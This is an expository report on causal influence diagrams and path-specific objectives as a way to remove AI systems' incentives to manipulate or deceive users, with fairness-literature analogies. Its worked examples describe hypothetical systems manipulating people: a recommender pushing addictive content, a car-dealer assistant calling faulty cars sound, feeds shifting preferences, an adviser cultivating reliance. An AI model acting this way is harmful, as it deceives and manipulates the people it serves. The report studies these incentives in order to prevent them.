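# Causal definitions of manipulation and deception as a guide to which influence paths an AI objective should block

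## Causal models of an agent that influences a person

AI safety researchers usually call it manipulation or deception when an AI system does well at its task by changing a person's beliefs, preferences or choices in some objectionable way. A news feed may get more clicks from a reader whose opinions have hardened. A chatbot trained on its users' ratings may get a better rating for a false but pleasing answer. Such behaviour can arise without anyone programming it, whenever training rewards a result and one way to get that result is to influence the person.

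One proposed remedy, a path-specific objective, trains the system to ignore any reward that arrives by causal routes the designer chooses. Philosophers and computer scientists have written definitions of manipulation and deception, several of them in the same causal terms, and a designer might use a good definition to decide which routes to block. Some of these definitions depend on what the influencer intends. Others depend on what happens to the person influenced, who may end up with a false belief, end up worse off, or be moved by something other than reasons. Comparing the definitions requires a few formal tools, most of which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality.

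### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and functions that determine each variable from its direct causes. The variables under study are called endogenous. Each has its own exogenous variable, which represents whatever the modeller has left out. The exogenous variables are independent of one another and follow a probability distribution. They are the only source of chance in the model, since everything else follows from them deterministically. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the model into a graph, which must contain no loops.

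*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecture. Putting the lecture online ($L$) affects students' test scores ($T$) both directly and through attendance ($A$), so the graph has two paths from $L$ to $T$. The paper's example has no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose half the students are diligent and always attend, and the other half attend only if the lecture is not online. Every student scores 50 points, plus 30 for attending, plus 10 if there is an online version to revise from. Whether a student is diligent is the exogenous variable behind attendance, and the score is $T = 50 + 30A + 10L$, where $A$ and $L$ are 1 for yes and 0 for no.

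An intervention, such as $do(L=1)$, replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. This differs from observing that $L=1$. If lecturers tend to go online in weeks when many students are ill, an online lecture is evidence of illness, but not if an intervention forced it online. A variable's value under an intervention is called its potential response, so $T_l$ is the score under $do(L=l)$. When the lecture is offline, all students attend and score 80. When it is online, the diligent students score 90 and the others 60, for an average of 75.

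Going online thus lowers the average score by five points, but that figure is the sum of a loss and a gain, and separating them requires a nested potential response. The expression $T_{A_l}$ denotes the score a student would get if the lecture stayed offline but attendance took the value it would have had with the lecture online. To calculate it, we first find each student's attendance under $do(L=1)$, where the diligent students attend and the others do not. We then put that attendance into the function for the score while keeping $L$ at its actual value of 0. The diligent students score 80 and the others 50, an average of 65. Going online therefore lowers the average by 15 points through attendance alone, and the direct effect raises it by ten.

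A lecturer could not observe that 65 by running the course, because it combines two worlds and no student lives through both. Carey (2024) similarly argues in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that experiments alone cannot reveal the clicks a user would have given if a feed had never changed their opinions, and that estimating them takes further assumptions about how the person works.

### Decisions, utilities and other agents

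The model so far does not represent anyone's choices. An influence diagram adds decision and utility nodes to the graph. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls it a causal influence diagram when its arrows represent causation. Utility nodes have numerical values and do not affect other nodes. Unlike other arrows, an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

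Adding functions and probabilities to the diagram gives a structural causal influence model. Every endogenous variable has a function except the decision, whose function the agent supplies. This function is the agent's policy, which maps what the agent observes to what it does and can use a private source of randomness. Once a policy is in place, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and nested potential responses work as before. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected utility. If the lecturer's utility is the average score, the optimal policy is to stay offline, which gives an average of 80 rather than 75.

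An "agent" here can be a lecturer, or a trained network whose outputs one can usefully treat as a policy for maximising something. The model can describe either the world as it is or the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *The Reasons that Agents Act* because an agent's intentions depend on its beliefs. Most of the results below concern a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a long task.

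A model of this kind represents a person as a variable that responds to the agent according to a fixed function. Sometimes this is too simple, for instance when it matters what the person wanted or how they would respond to being influenced. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the models to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. The extended model is a causal game, or a structural causal game if it includes structural functions. An agent's optimal policy now depends on the other agents' policies, so the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

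The running example is a hiring game. A worker is either hard-working, with probability $p$, or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. The firm sees the worker's education but not the worker's temperament. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. If $p$ is at least one third, the game has an equilibrium in which both types go to university and the firm hires only graduates. The lazy worker gets the job by changing what the firm sees, although in this equilibrium the firm learns nothing about temperament from a degree.

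In a game, the effect of an intervention also depends on whether the other agents learn of it before they choose their policies. Suppose somebody forces the worker to attend university. The firm will keep hiring graduates if it has already fixed its policy, but it may interpret degrees differently if it learns of the change first. Similarly, a person who finds out how a recommender works may stop reacting to it as before, so a model has to specify which case it describes.

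### Instrumental control incentives

The next tool identifies the variables that an agent has reason to influence, meaning those it would gain from controlling and is able to affect. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would gain from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler has no effect on it. He can use the sprinkler to make the grass greener.

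The definition of an instrumental control incentive captures this combination of use and ability with a nested potential response. Let $D$ be the decision, $U$ the total utility and $X$ the variable in question. Carey and colleagues, who at that stage called it simply a control incentive, spell out every condition: the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some situation $pa_D$ that the agent might observe, and some alternative decision $d$, such that

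$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid pa_D\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid pa_D\,].$$

The right-hand side is the expected utility of following the optimal policy. The left-hand side is the expected utility when the agent follows that policy but $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$. We can picture the agent's decision as two copies, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it by every other route. If changing the first copy alone can change the expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over $X$.

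The lecturer has a control incentive over attendance. The optimal policy yields 80, but it would yield only 65 if attendance were what it would be for an online lecture. The optimal policy here keeps attendance where it is. The formula requires only that the two figures differ, so it also covers an agent that benefits from holding a variable steady, such as a feed that does best when its readers never develop a new interest.

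Checking the formula requires knowing all the functions and probabilities, which nobody does for a real reader. Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone is often enough. A diagram with one decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from $D$ to a utility node $U$ that passes through $X$, written $D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$.

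If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect $X$, so $X_d$ is the same as $X$, or $X$ cannot affect utility, so changing it makes no difference. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal for any functions. For the case where such a path does exist, Carey builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and utility is the last copy. The only optimal decision is 1, and sending a 0 through $X$ instead lowers utility from 1 to 0.

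A missing path rules out the incentive, but a path that is present shows only that some choice of functions would create it. In the actual system, the incentive may be tiny or absent. For example, an arrow from attendance to scores would pass the test even if attendance made no difference to scores. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller cannot use the graph to rank incentives by strength and must already know what causes what. They add that many of those causal facts follow from how the designers built the system. This is true of the arrow from clicks to reward, but hardly of the arrow from a post to a reader's opinion.

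That second arrow matters in their main example, where a system chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so influenced opinions lie on a path from decision to utility. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the incentive could lead the system to choose posts that stir up strong feeling, because a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, and the system might gain from controlling them if it could. But like Mr Jones's weather, they are outside the system's control, so it has no instrumental control incentive over them. tom4everitt, Ward and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that even a single post can affect the user who judges it, because people usually read a post before deciding whether to like it.

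Instrumental control incentives do not cover side effects. Suppose the posts that get the most clicks also make people anxious, but the anxiety does not affect clicks. The system then has no instrumental control incentive over anxiety, even if the posts cause a lot of it. Carey introduces a broader concept, the impact incentive, to cover such effects.

The graphical test can also miss an incentive when there are several agents. Everitt, Fox and their co-authors describe a common training set-up in which one component, the actor, chooses actions to get a high score from another, the critic, which aims to predict the real reward. No path runs from the state of the world to the actor's utility, which is just the score. Yet the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic's scores adapt to the rewards that follow. One can apply the single-decision test while holding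 the other agents' policies fixed, but that ignores the adaptation that causes the problem.

### A recommender with two ways to succeed

Ward and colleagues adapted an even smaller example from Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work on recommender systems, and this report uses it to test the definitions. A user prefers either comedy or drama, each with probability 0.5. The system observes this preference, having inferred it from past interactions, and then shows comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches only if the content matches the preference or is addictive. The system's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not.

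The system has nine deterministic policies because it has three options for each of two kinds of user. Four of these policies are optimal. Ward and colleagues call the one that always matches the user's preference "helpful" and the one that always shows addictive content "manipulative". The other two match the preference of one kind of user and show addictive content to the other. They also describe an intervention that makes the user immune to temptation, so that the user watches only content that matches. The last column gives each policy's expected utility under this intervention.

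| Policy | Comedy lover sees | Drama lover sees | Expected utility | With an immune user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | comedy | drama | 1 | 1 |
| Addictive | addictive | addictive | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | addictive | drama | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always comedy | comedy | comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Most people would say that the first two policies treat the user very differently. The objective does not distinguish between them, because it counts watching regardless of why the user watched. Training that only maximises expected utility could produce either policy.

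The graphical test does not separate them either. It finds an instrumental control incentive over watching, and the formula gives the same result. For a user who prefers comedy, an optimal policy earns 1, and setting watching to what it would have been after a drama lowers that to 0. This holds for all four optimal policies because the incentive is a property of the decision problem. There is no such incentive over the user's preference, which is settled before the system acts. Addictive content gets the user to watch without changing that preference, so an objective that ignored effects on preferences would change nothing in this model. All of the system's influence on the user, welcome or unwelcome, goes through the arrow from content to watching. An objective that ignored that arrow would therefore remove the reward for showing people what they like as well as the reward for showing them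 addictive content.

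## How a path-specific objective removes an incentive

A designer who wants to reward good service but not manipulation has to specify which effects of an action should count. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this by dividing the agent's environment into two parts. The agent may freely try to change the robust state, $S$, but should not use the delicate state, $Z$, as a means to its ends. In a recommender, customer loyalty might belong to the robust state and users' preferences to the delicate one. Training then gives the agent credit for all the effects of its action except those that pass through $Z$.

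### Delicate state

A state is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that a good reward for it is hard to write, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily bring about harm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to treat as delicate is partly an ethical choice, but they list several sources of subtlety. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible values, as with political opinions, or nobody might trust the designers to write one. A reward can also be clear but unenforceable. If the delicate state is the memory that holds the reward function, an agent that rewrites it also deletes the penalty for doing so. Sometimes the law forbids the reward. For example, a trading system that profits by deliberately moving a price may be manipulating the market. Designers may also keep a variable out of the reward because another part of the system relies on it,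 as when a second agent uses it to measure performance.

Leaving $Z$ out of the reward function does not solve the problem, as the click-maximising feed showed. In the general model, the agent observes both parts of the state at each time step and then acts. Both parts of the next state depend on the action and on the whole current state. An action can therefore affect a later reward by changing $Z$ directly, or by changing $S$ in a way that later changes $Z$.

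### Effects along chosen paths

Blocking a causal path means replacing the values it would have carried. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) shows how to do this for any set of arrows, using an action $x$ and a reference action $x^*$. Each variable receives the values that follow from $x$ along unblocked arrows and the values that would have followed from $x^*$ along blocked ones. The path-specific effect is the difference between the outcome in this hybrid model and the outcome in the original model under $x^*$.

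Pearl's illustration has three equations, to which we can add invented numbers. Let $v = x$, $w = v + x$ and $y = vw$. Moving $x$ from 1 to 2 raises $y$ from 2 to 8. Suppose we want only the part of this effect that travels from $x$ to $v$ to $w$ to $y$. We then keep the old value of $x$ in the equation for $w$, and the old value of $v$ in the equation for $y$. This gives $v = 2$, $w = 2 + 1 = 3$ and $y = 1 \times 3 = 3$, so this path accounts for 1 of the total rise of 6. Such an effect is hard to measure because $v$ has to be 2 in the equation for $w$ and 1 in the equation for $y$.

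The blocked arrows carry the values that would have occurred under the reference action. Pearl calls effects of this kind natural, in contrast to controlled effects, where an experimenter sets the intermediate variable to a chosen level. Suppose a drug helps a patient only in combination with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin. It does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor fixes the aspirin at some dose above zero. The natural version suits delicate states because the designer only has to specify a default behavior for the agent, not the correct opinion for anyone to hold.

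### The objective

To turn this measure into something an agent can maximise, Farquhar and colleagues consider one decision at a time. They assume some policy $\pi$ for the agent's later decisions, which leaves a model with a single decision, as the test for instrumental control incentives requires. They then pick a default action $\bar a$ and block every arrow from an action or the robust state into a future delicate state. The path-specific objective for an action $a$ is the path-specific effect on total reward of taking $a$ instead of $\bar a$, with those arrows blocked.

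This simplifies a good deal. After the cut, nothing the agent does can alter $Z$ in the modified model, so $Z$ takes the values it would have had under the default action, written $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$. Every function that has the delicate state as an input now receives $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$, and everything else works as before. Up to a constant, the objective is therefore

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a},$$

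which is the total reward when the agent takes $a$ now and follows $\pi$ later, while the delicate state develops as if the agent had taken $\bar a$. The constant is the expected reward of the default action. It is the same for every $a$, so it has no influence on the choice.

The cut graph contains no directed path from the action to the delicate state $Z$, so by the graphical criterion it admits no instrumental control incentive over $Z$. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective is an ordinary optimal agent in the cut graph, so it has no such incentive either. In the real world, the agent's actions can still change $Z$, and the agent still observes $Z$ and adapts to it.

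In the lecture example, suppose we treat attendance as delicate and make an offline lecture the default. All students attend an offline lecture, so the objective is calculated as if everyone attends whatever the lecturer does. Under this objective, an offline lecture scores 80 and an online one scores $50 + 30 + 10 = 90$. The lecturer therefore goes online, half the students stop attending, and the real average falls to 75. A lecturer who simply maximised scores would have stayed offline to keep students attending, but removing the incentive to control a variable also removes any incentive to protect it.

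### Choosing the natural distribution

The delicate state's natural distribution consists of the values the state is assumed to take by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways for a designer to supply these values.

| Method | Value used for the delicate state | What the designer needs | Version in the recommender simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become under a trusted default policy | A simulation of the whole system | Preferences after random recommendations |
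| State baseline | What a rule predicts from the current state | Knowledge of how the state normally changes | Each user's favourite topic gains a little at every step |
| Fixed state | Its current or initial value | A record of that value | Preferences at the start |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as heuristics. Fixing the state makes sense when a designer expects it to change little. In all three cases, the substituted value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation. Using the values that the agent's own behaviour produces would restore the ordinary training objective, with the incentive intact.

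A path-specific objective depends heavily on whether the default policy is trustworthy, because the default can also shape people. The objective then treats those effects as the natural course of events.

### Barging past someone to reach an ice cream

A toy problem shows how the fixed-state version works. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long route, it always arrives too late and earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the short route. The person's position is the delicate state.

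An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific objective evaluates every plan with the person fixed where they are now. On that assumption, barging achieves nothing because the person would still be in the way afterwards, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. Farquhar and colleagues intend this lower score because they assume the reward leaves out something that matters. They also score both agents on a corrected reward that deducts 11 for barging, which gives the ordinary agent −1 and the path-specific agent 1. A designer could have used the corrected reward from the start in such a simple case, but the method is for cases where nobody knows how to write it.

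If the agent has a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. The objective then fixes the person's position as "river" for the next decision, and the agent takes the short way. Its average reward is 1.43, and its average corrected reward is 0.9. An agent that still refused to use the short way would score lower on the corrected reward, because the harm has already happened. The method therefore differs from proposals that penalise an agent for any change to a variable. The path-specific agent has no incentive to push the person into the river or to pull them out.

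### A simulated recommender

The second experiment uses a simulation that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, each of several small neural networks receives a sample of users, chooses an article for each user, and gets a reward of 1 for every click. A type's current preferences determine how likely its users are to click. Clicking makes them more loyal, so they appear more often, and seeing an article makes them more interested in articles of that kind. Every 10 steps, the networks with the best scores replace those with the worst.

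Unmodified, this process favours networks whose users are becoming more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may try to earn loyalty by being good but should not try to change what people like. They calculated the scores used for replacement as if preferences had followed their natural distribution. They ran each version with 100 random seeds and 2,000 steps per run.

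All three ways of choosing the natural distribution slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. But preferences still drifted under every version. They drifted even when the recommendations were random, because these users grow more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topic more often, so it shifts their preferences faster just by predicting well.

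Krueger's team had proposed a different remedy, moving the networks to new groups of users at every step. This looked effective early on, mainly because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, which caused preferences to drift further.

The researchers wrote the rules that the simulated users follow, so the experiment tests the mechanism but provides little evidence of how far a real person's tastes would move. In the ice cream case, the researchers checked the outcome against a corrected reward, but they could not do so here. They write that they do not really understand what desirable behaviour towards user preferences would be.

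### Stability and side effects

The random recommender changed people's preferences even though it had no incentive to. For the method to make a system safe, the delicate state must therefore also be stable, meaning that side effects not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. In their similar comparison with computer security, making users type a command before they delete their files prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker, while a password helps against both. Path-specific objectives suit systems that are already safe from accidents but not from attack.

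One counterexample can show that a state is unstable, but it is hard to see what would prove a state stable. An agent with other aims might happen to do anything a deliberate manipulator does, so a manipulable state cannot be stable under every possible behaviour. Stability is therefore an empirical matter of degree. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. I expect this hypothesis to be weakest for a system that supplies a large share of what someone reads.

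The harder cases are side effects that come with the reward. Suppose the article that most interests a reader, given their current views, would also radicalise them. A path-specific recommender will show it, because the reader as they are now would click on it. Carey gives a similar example of persuasive videos that people would choose even before their preferences had changed. Farquhar and colleagues call these incentivised side effects and leave them to future work.

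A comment under Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) describes a case in which a path-specific objective works. A feed plans a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves the first time they don't click. A cat post gets a click half the time. A panda post gets one only 40 per cent of the time, but anyone who clicks on it comes to like pandas so much that they click on every later panda post. Five cat posts bring in about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts bring in 2, so an ordinary recommender chooses pandas. A path-specific objective holds opinions at their original values, which lowers the figure for pandas to 0.66, so the recommender chooses cats. But if the first panda post had a 55 per cent chance of a click, the path-specific recommender would choose pandas even with opinions held fixed, and it would create as many panda enthusiasts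 as the ordinary one.

### What experiments cannot reveal

Computing the objective requires knowing what reward would follow if the agent took one action while the delicate state responded to another. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found the exact condition under which experiments cannot determine this reward. It holds when an open path leads from the action to some variable, and that variable affects the outcome through both an open path and a blocked one. They call this variable a recanting witness, because it takes the value it would have if the action had happened on one path, and if it had not on the other. The variable $v$ in the three equations above is an example.

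Their example is AZT, a drug for AIDS patients. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics used to treat it. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would be without AZT. Pneumonia would have to take its value with AZT when it affects survival directly, but its value without AZT when it determines antibiotic use, so no experiment can answer the question. We can answer the same question about painkillers, because patients take them for the headaches that AZT causes, and in this model headaches affect survival in no other way.

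The proof relies on two models that give identical results in every experiment. We can restate them using a news feed. Suppose two thirds of readers hold a certain opinion after seeing feed A, and one third hold it after seeing feed B. In the first model, every reader holds the opinion after exactly one of the feeds. In the second, a third of readers always hold it, a third never do, and a third hold it only after feed A. Assigning readers to feeds at random cannot distinguish the models, because we never observe how the same reader would have responded to both feeds.

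In the general model of Farquhar and colleagues, the robust state just after the action is a recanting witness because it affects reward directly and also affects later delicate states through an arrow that the objective blocks. The problem disappears when the effects last only one step, since the blocked arrows then all start at the action itself. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments can identify effects of this kind if the variables have no hidden common causes. They add that linear models also avoid the problem. In a simulation, the designer can make the extra assumptions needed to calculate the effect. For real users, Carey points to work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who infer a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over long-term use.

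Farquhar and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, because the action cannot affect the value substituted for $Z$ under any of their approximations. Armstrong and Gorman had already raised a difficulty for this kind of argument when they criticized Carey and colleagues' proposal to reward a feed for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions.

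In their example, a game company's system chooses opponents for new players and earns money when the players buy weapons. The player knows that a longsword and a flashy, more expensive mace are equally good. If the player loses to a stronger opponent who has the mace, they come to overrate it and buy one. The designers treat the player's ranking of weapons as delicate and tell the system to predict purchases from the original ranking. But watching the mace in use also teaches the player how to fight with it. In the system's data, players who overrate the mace always know how to use it, and players who rank the weapons equally know only how to use the sword. The objective requires a prediction for a player who ranks the weapons equally but knows how to use the mace, and the data contains no such player.

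Different models fit the data equally well. In one, the changed ranking causes the expensive purchases, so the system predicts, as the designers intended, that the player will buy the cheaper sword. In another, knowledge of the mace causes them, so resetting the ranking makes no difference and the system keeps matching new players with mace-wielding opponents. More data may include a few players with the missing combination, but they are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on the artist's behavior.

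Carey and colleagues warned that removing an incentive over one variable achieves little if another variable can act as its proxy. They suggested training the click predictor on users who had each seen only one post, or using a model that assumes posts do not affect one another. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post replied that the independence assumption is false in practice, and that using one post per user would leave far less training data. A member of Carey's team accepted that the agent might still influence the ranking as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was worse, because an agent with a good enough proxy can learn to act just as if it were manipulating the original variable.

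### Related proposals and later work

Several older safety proposals have the same structure. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes one of them, the counterfactual oracle. It answers questions and earns the reward it would have earned if nobody had read the answer, so it gains nothing from a prediction that comes true only because people believed it. Farquhar and colleagues give other examples, including a recommender that is rewarded according to a frozen model of its user's preferences (a fixed-state baseline). In another scheme, decoupled approval, the agent receives feedback on a different action from the one it took, so it cannot improve that feedback by tampering with the process that produces it. Jessica Taylor proposed the general idea in 2016, mostly for single-step decisions.

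In the later version of their paper, Carey and colleagues call such proposals path-specific objectives and revise their own example. The feed is now rewarded for the clicks a user would give after seeing inert posts that leave opinions unchanged, so a default action replaces the frozen model. Carey's thesis, which contains this text, adds that the delicate variable must be robust to unintentional influence, and that whether it is robust remains an open question in every example.

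Researchers have tried path-specific objectives in small games of deception, but there appear to be few direct applications from 2025 and 2026. The closest method is *MONA* (2025), which trains an agent by crediting each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The paper uses the same graphical criterion to prove that the agent has a control incentive over those two rewards and the state that immediately follows its action, but over no later state or reward, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over all of them. The designer doesn't have to decide which later states are delicate, because MONA blocks the routes through all of them. However, the agent also loses its own reasons to plan ahead through the robust state, and has to get them from the overseer's approval instead. It still has an incentive to influence that approval, which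 matters if the overseer is the person one wants to protect.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) takes a less closely related approach, removing an incentive by limiting how long a relationship lasts. In its minimal model, an AI adviser receives extra approval from a user who has come to rely on it, so it may gain overall by encouraging reliance, even at an immediate loss. If the relationship resets often enough, the extra approval never makes up for that loss. A cap on the adviser's influence does not remove the incentive if some reliance can still build up. Setting the extra approval to zero removes it, and a path-specific objective that treated reliance as delicate would presumably have much the same effect. Unlike that objective, a reset does not require anyone to estimate how the user would have behaved without the adviser's influence.

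## What a rule for choosing paths has to supply

To set up a path-specific objective, a designer needs a causal graph, a default action, a policy for later decisions and a list of edges to block. The mathematics works for any list of edges. Farquhar and colleagues simplify this by asking only which variables are delicate, since the edges to block follow from that. But they call deciding what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision" and leave it to the designer.

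A definition of manipulation or deception could take over some of this work if it led to a path-selection rule, meaning any rule that takes a causal model and returns the edges to block. Given how the objective works and what it is for, such a rule has to pass five tests:

- It returns edges, and does so before training.
- It leaves useful influence open.
- It does not need a ranking of the beliefs or preferences that the recipient (the person influenced) might end up with.
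- It relies on variables that somebody can observe or estimate.
- The influence that remains after the blocking is safe as a side effect.

### Judging acts and selecting edges

Most definitions apply to something an agent has done or to a policy it follows. Suppose a car dealer's automated assistant can tell a customer that a used car is sound or faulty, or say nothing. Half the cars are sound, and the assistant knows which. The customer believes whatever the assistant says and buys only after hearing that the car is sound. The assistant earns 1 for each sale. It earns 0.5 on average if it reports honestly and 1 if it calls every car sound.

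Any plausible definition of deception will distinguish the lie about a faulty car from the true report about a sound one, but in the causal graph both messages reach the customer through the same arrow, from message to belief. If the designer blocks that arrow and makes silence the default, the objective scores every sale as if the assistant had said nothing, and all policies score 0. If the default is an honest report, they all score 0.5. Either way, the assistant loses its incentive to tell the truth as well as its incentive to lie, and if inspecting the cars lowers its score at all, it will stop inspecting them. The definition therefore doesn't give the designer a useful arrow to block unless the modeller can split the channel into finer nodes.

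A designer might instead train an ordinary agent first, apply the definition to the policy it learned, and block the edges that this policy exploited. This does not amount to a rule, because the result can depend on which optimal policy training produces, even when the causal model is the same. In the recommender with two ways to succeed, the helpful and addictive policies are both optimal. The designer would block the arrow from content to watching if training produced the addictive policy and nothing if it produced the helpful one. A rule that depends only on the model would have to consider all the optimal policies, for example by blocking any edge through which at least one of them manipulates the user. Here that rule would again block the arrow from content to watching, which good recommendations also need.

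Edges can fail to predict behaviour in other ways too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system with an incentive to manipulate may never act on it, for instance because it had too little data to learn how. A system can also manipulate without such an incentive. A language model may pick up manipulative habits by imitating internet text, and if its training never rewarded it for how readers responded, there is no path to block.

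### Usefulness, measurement and safety

Blocking every edge into a person would remove all incentives to manipulate them, but also all incentives to inform them. Carroll and colleagues criticise the similar idea of counting any change from a user's initial state as harm. People change anyway, and a news recommender that updates someone's beliefs may be helping them. A rule therefore has to distinguish between kinds of influence.

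The rule also has to do this without ranking the results, because treating states as delicate was meant to spare the designer that task. A designer who had such a ranking could usually put it into the reward, so a rule that needs one to select edges defeats much of the method's purpose. Whether a ranking is objectionable depends on the variable. Hardly anyone would object to a system that treats a true belief about a gearbox as better than a false one, but many would object to a company ranking their views on immigration.

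The objective also needs values for the variables that the rule selects. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and other psychological states are hard to observe, but note that the calculation still works if the designer knows the hidden part of the state and the agent does not. A definition may add other variables, such as what the agent intends or whether the recipient notices the influence. Carroll and colleagues explain that asking people is unreliable because users may be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

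Finally, blocking an edge changes what training rewards but leaves the real edge in place. The car dealer's customer still hears and believes the assistant. An assistant with no reason to prefer one message to another might say anything, and a customer who acts on it could easily buy a faulty car. The customer's belief is therefore not stable. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is more plausible for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward. Nobody can isolate the customer's belief, and a customer with a single trusted adviser also lacks the competing influences that may keep political beliefs steady.

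### Path-specific fairness

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning face a similar problem when they ask whether a protected attribute such as sex or race improperly influences a decision. Many of them think the answer depends on the path. Their standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), the university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Sex could thus affect admission directly or through the choice of department, and one might object only to the direct path.

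Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, ask the modeller to label variables because judging every path separately is tedious. A resolving variable is one through which the modeller accepts the attribute's influence, as many people would accept department choice. A proxy, such as an applicant's name, is a variable that the modeller thinks should not affect the decision. A sceptic objects to every path from the attribute to the decision unless it contains a resolving variable, whereas a benevolent modeller accepts every path unless it contains a proxy. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a thesis that includes this work, describes the labels as deliberate judgement calls.

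Delicate states resemble proxies in this scheme. The designer allows influence by default and marks the exceptions, so a harmful path that nobody thought of stays open.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute along disallowed paths, and they train predictors while keeping that effect close to zero. Their grounds for disallowing a path include human intuition, which they call the gold standard, and social consensus, for example that employers should not penalise women for having children. They also cite a 1996 court ruling whose test is whether the employer would have treated an employee of a different race or sex the same way, other things being equal.

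They add that the choice of paths depends on the domain. A construction firm may have good reason to let a fitness test influence hiring, even if men do better on it, but an accounting firm does not. The two firms could have identical causal graphs, so a rule based only on the graph cannot give the right answer for both. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise makes the choice depend on the domain and on what the variables mean.

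In most of this literature, a person decides which paths are unfair. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) calls these paths "user-specified", *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) simply postulates them, and *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes them as a matter for institutions to decide. Educational testing has a firmer basis for the choice. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) describes a framework in which group membership may affect answers to a test question through ability, because the test is meant to measure ability, but not directly. The purpose of an advice service might also settle which influence to allow, if its designers and users agreed on that purpose.

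*SPARC* (2024) comes closest to a path-selection rule, because it can be applied from the graph alone. It treats the direct path as unfair and paths through other variables as legitimate. Both parts of this rule have counterexamples. Nabi and Shpitser disallow an indirect path, from sex through the number of children to hiring. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college that might want to consider race directly, for affirmative action, while blocking its indirect influence through culturally biased tests.

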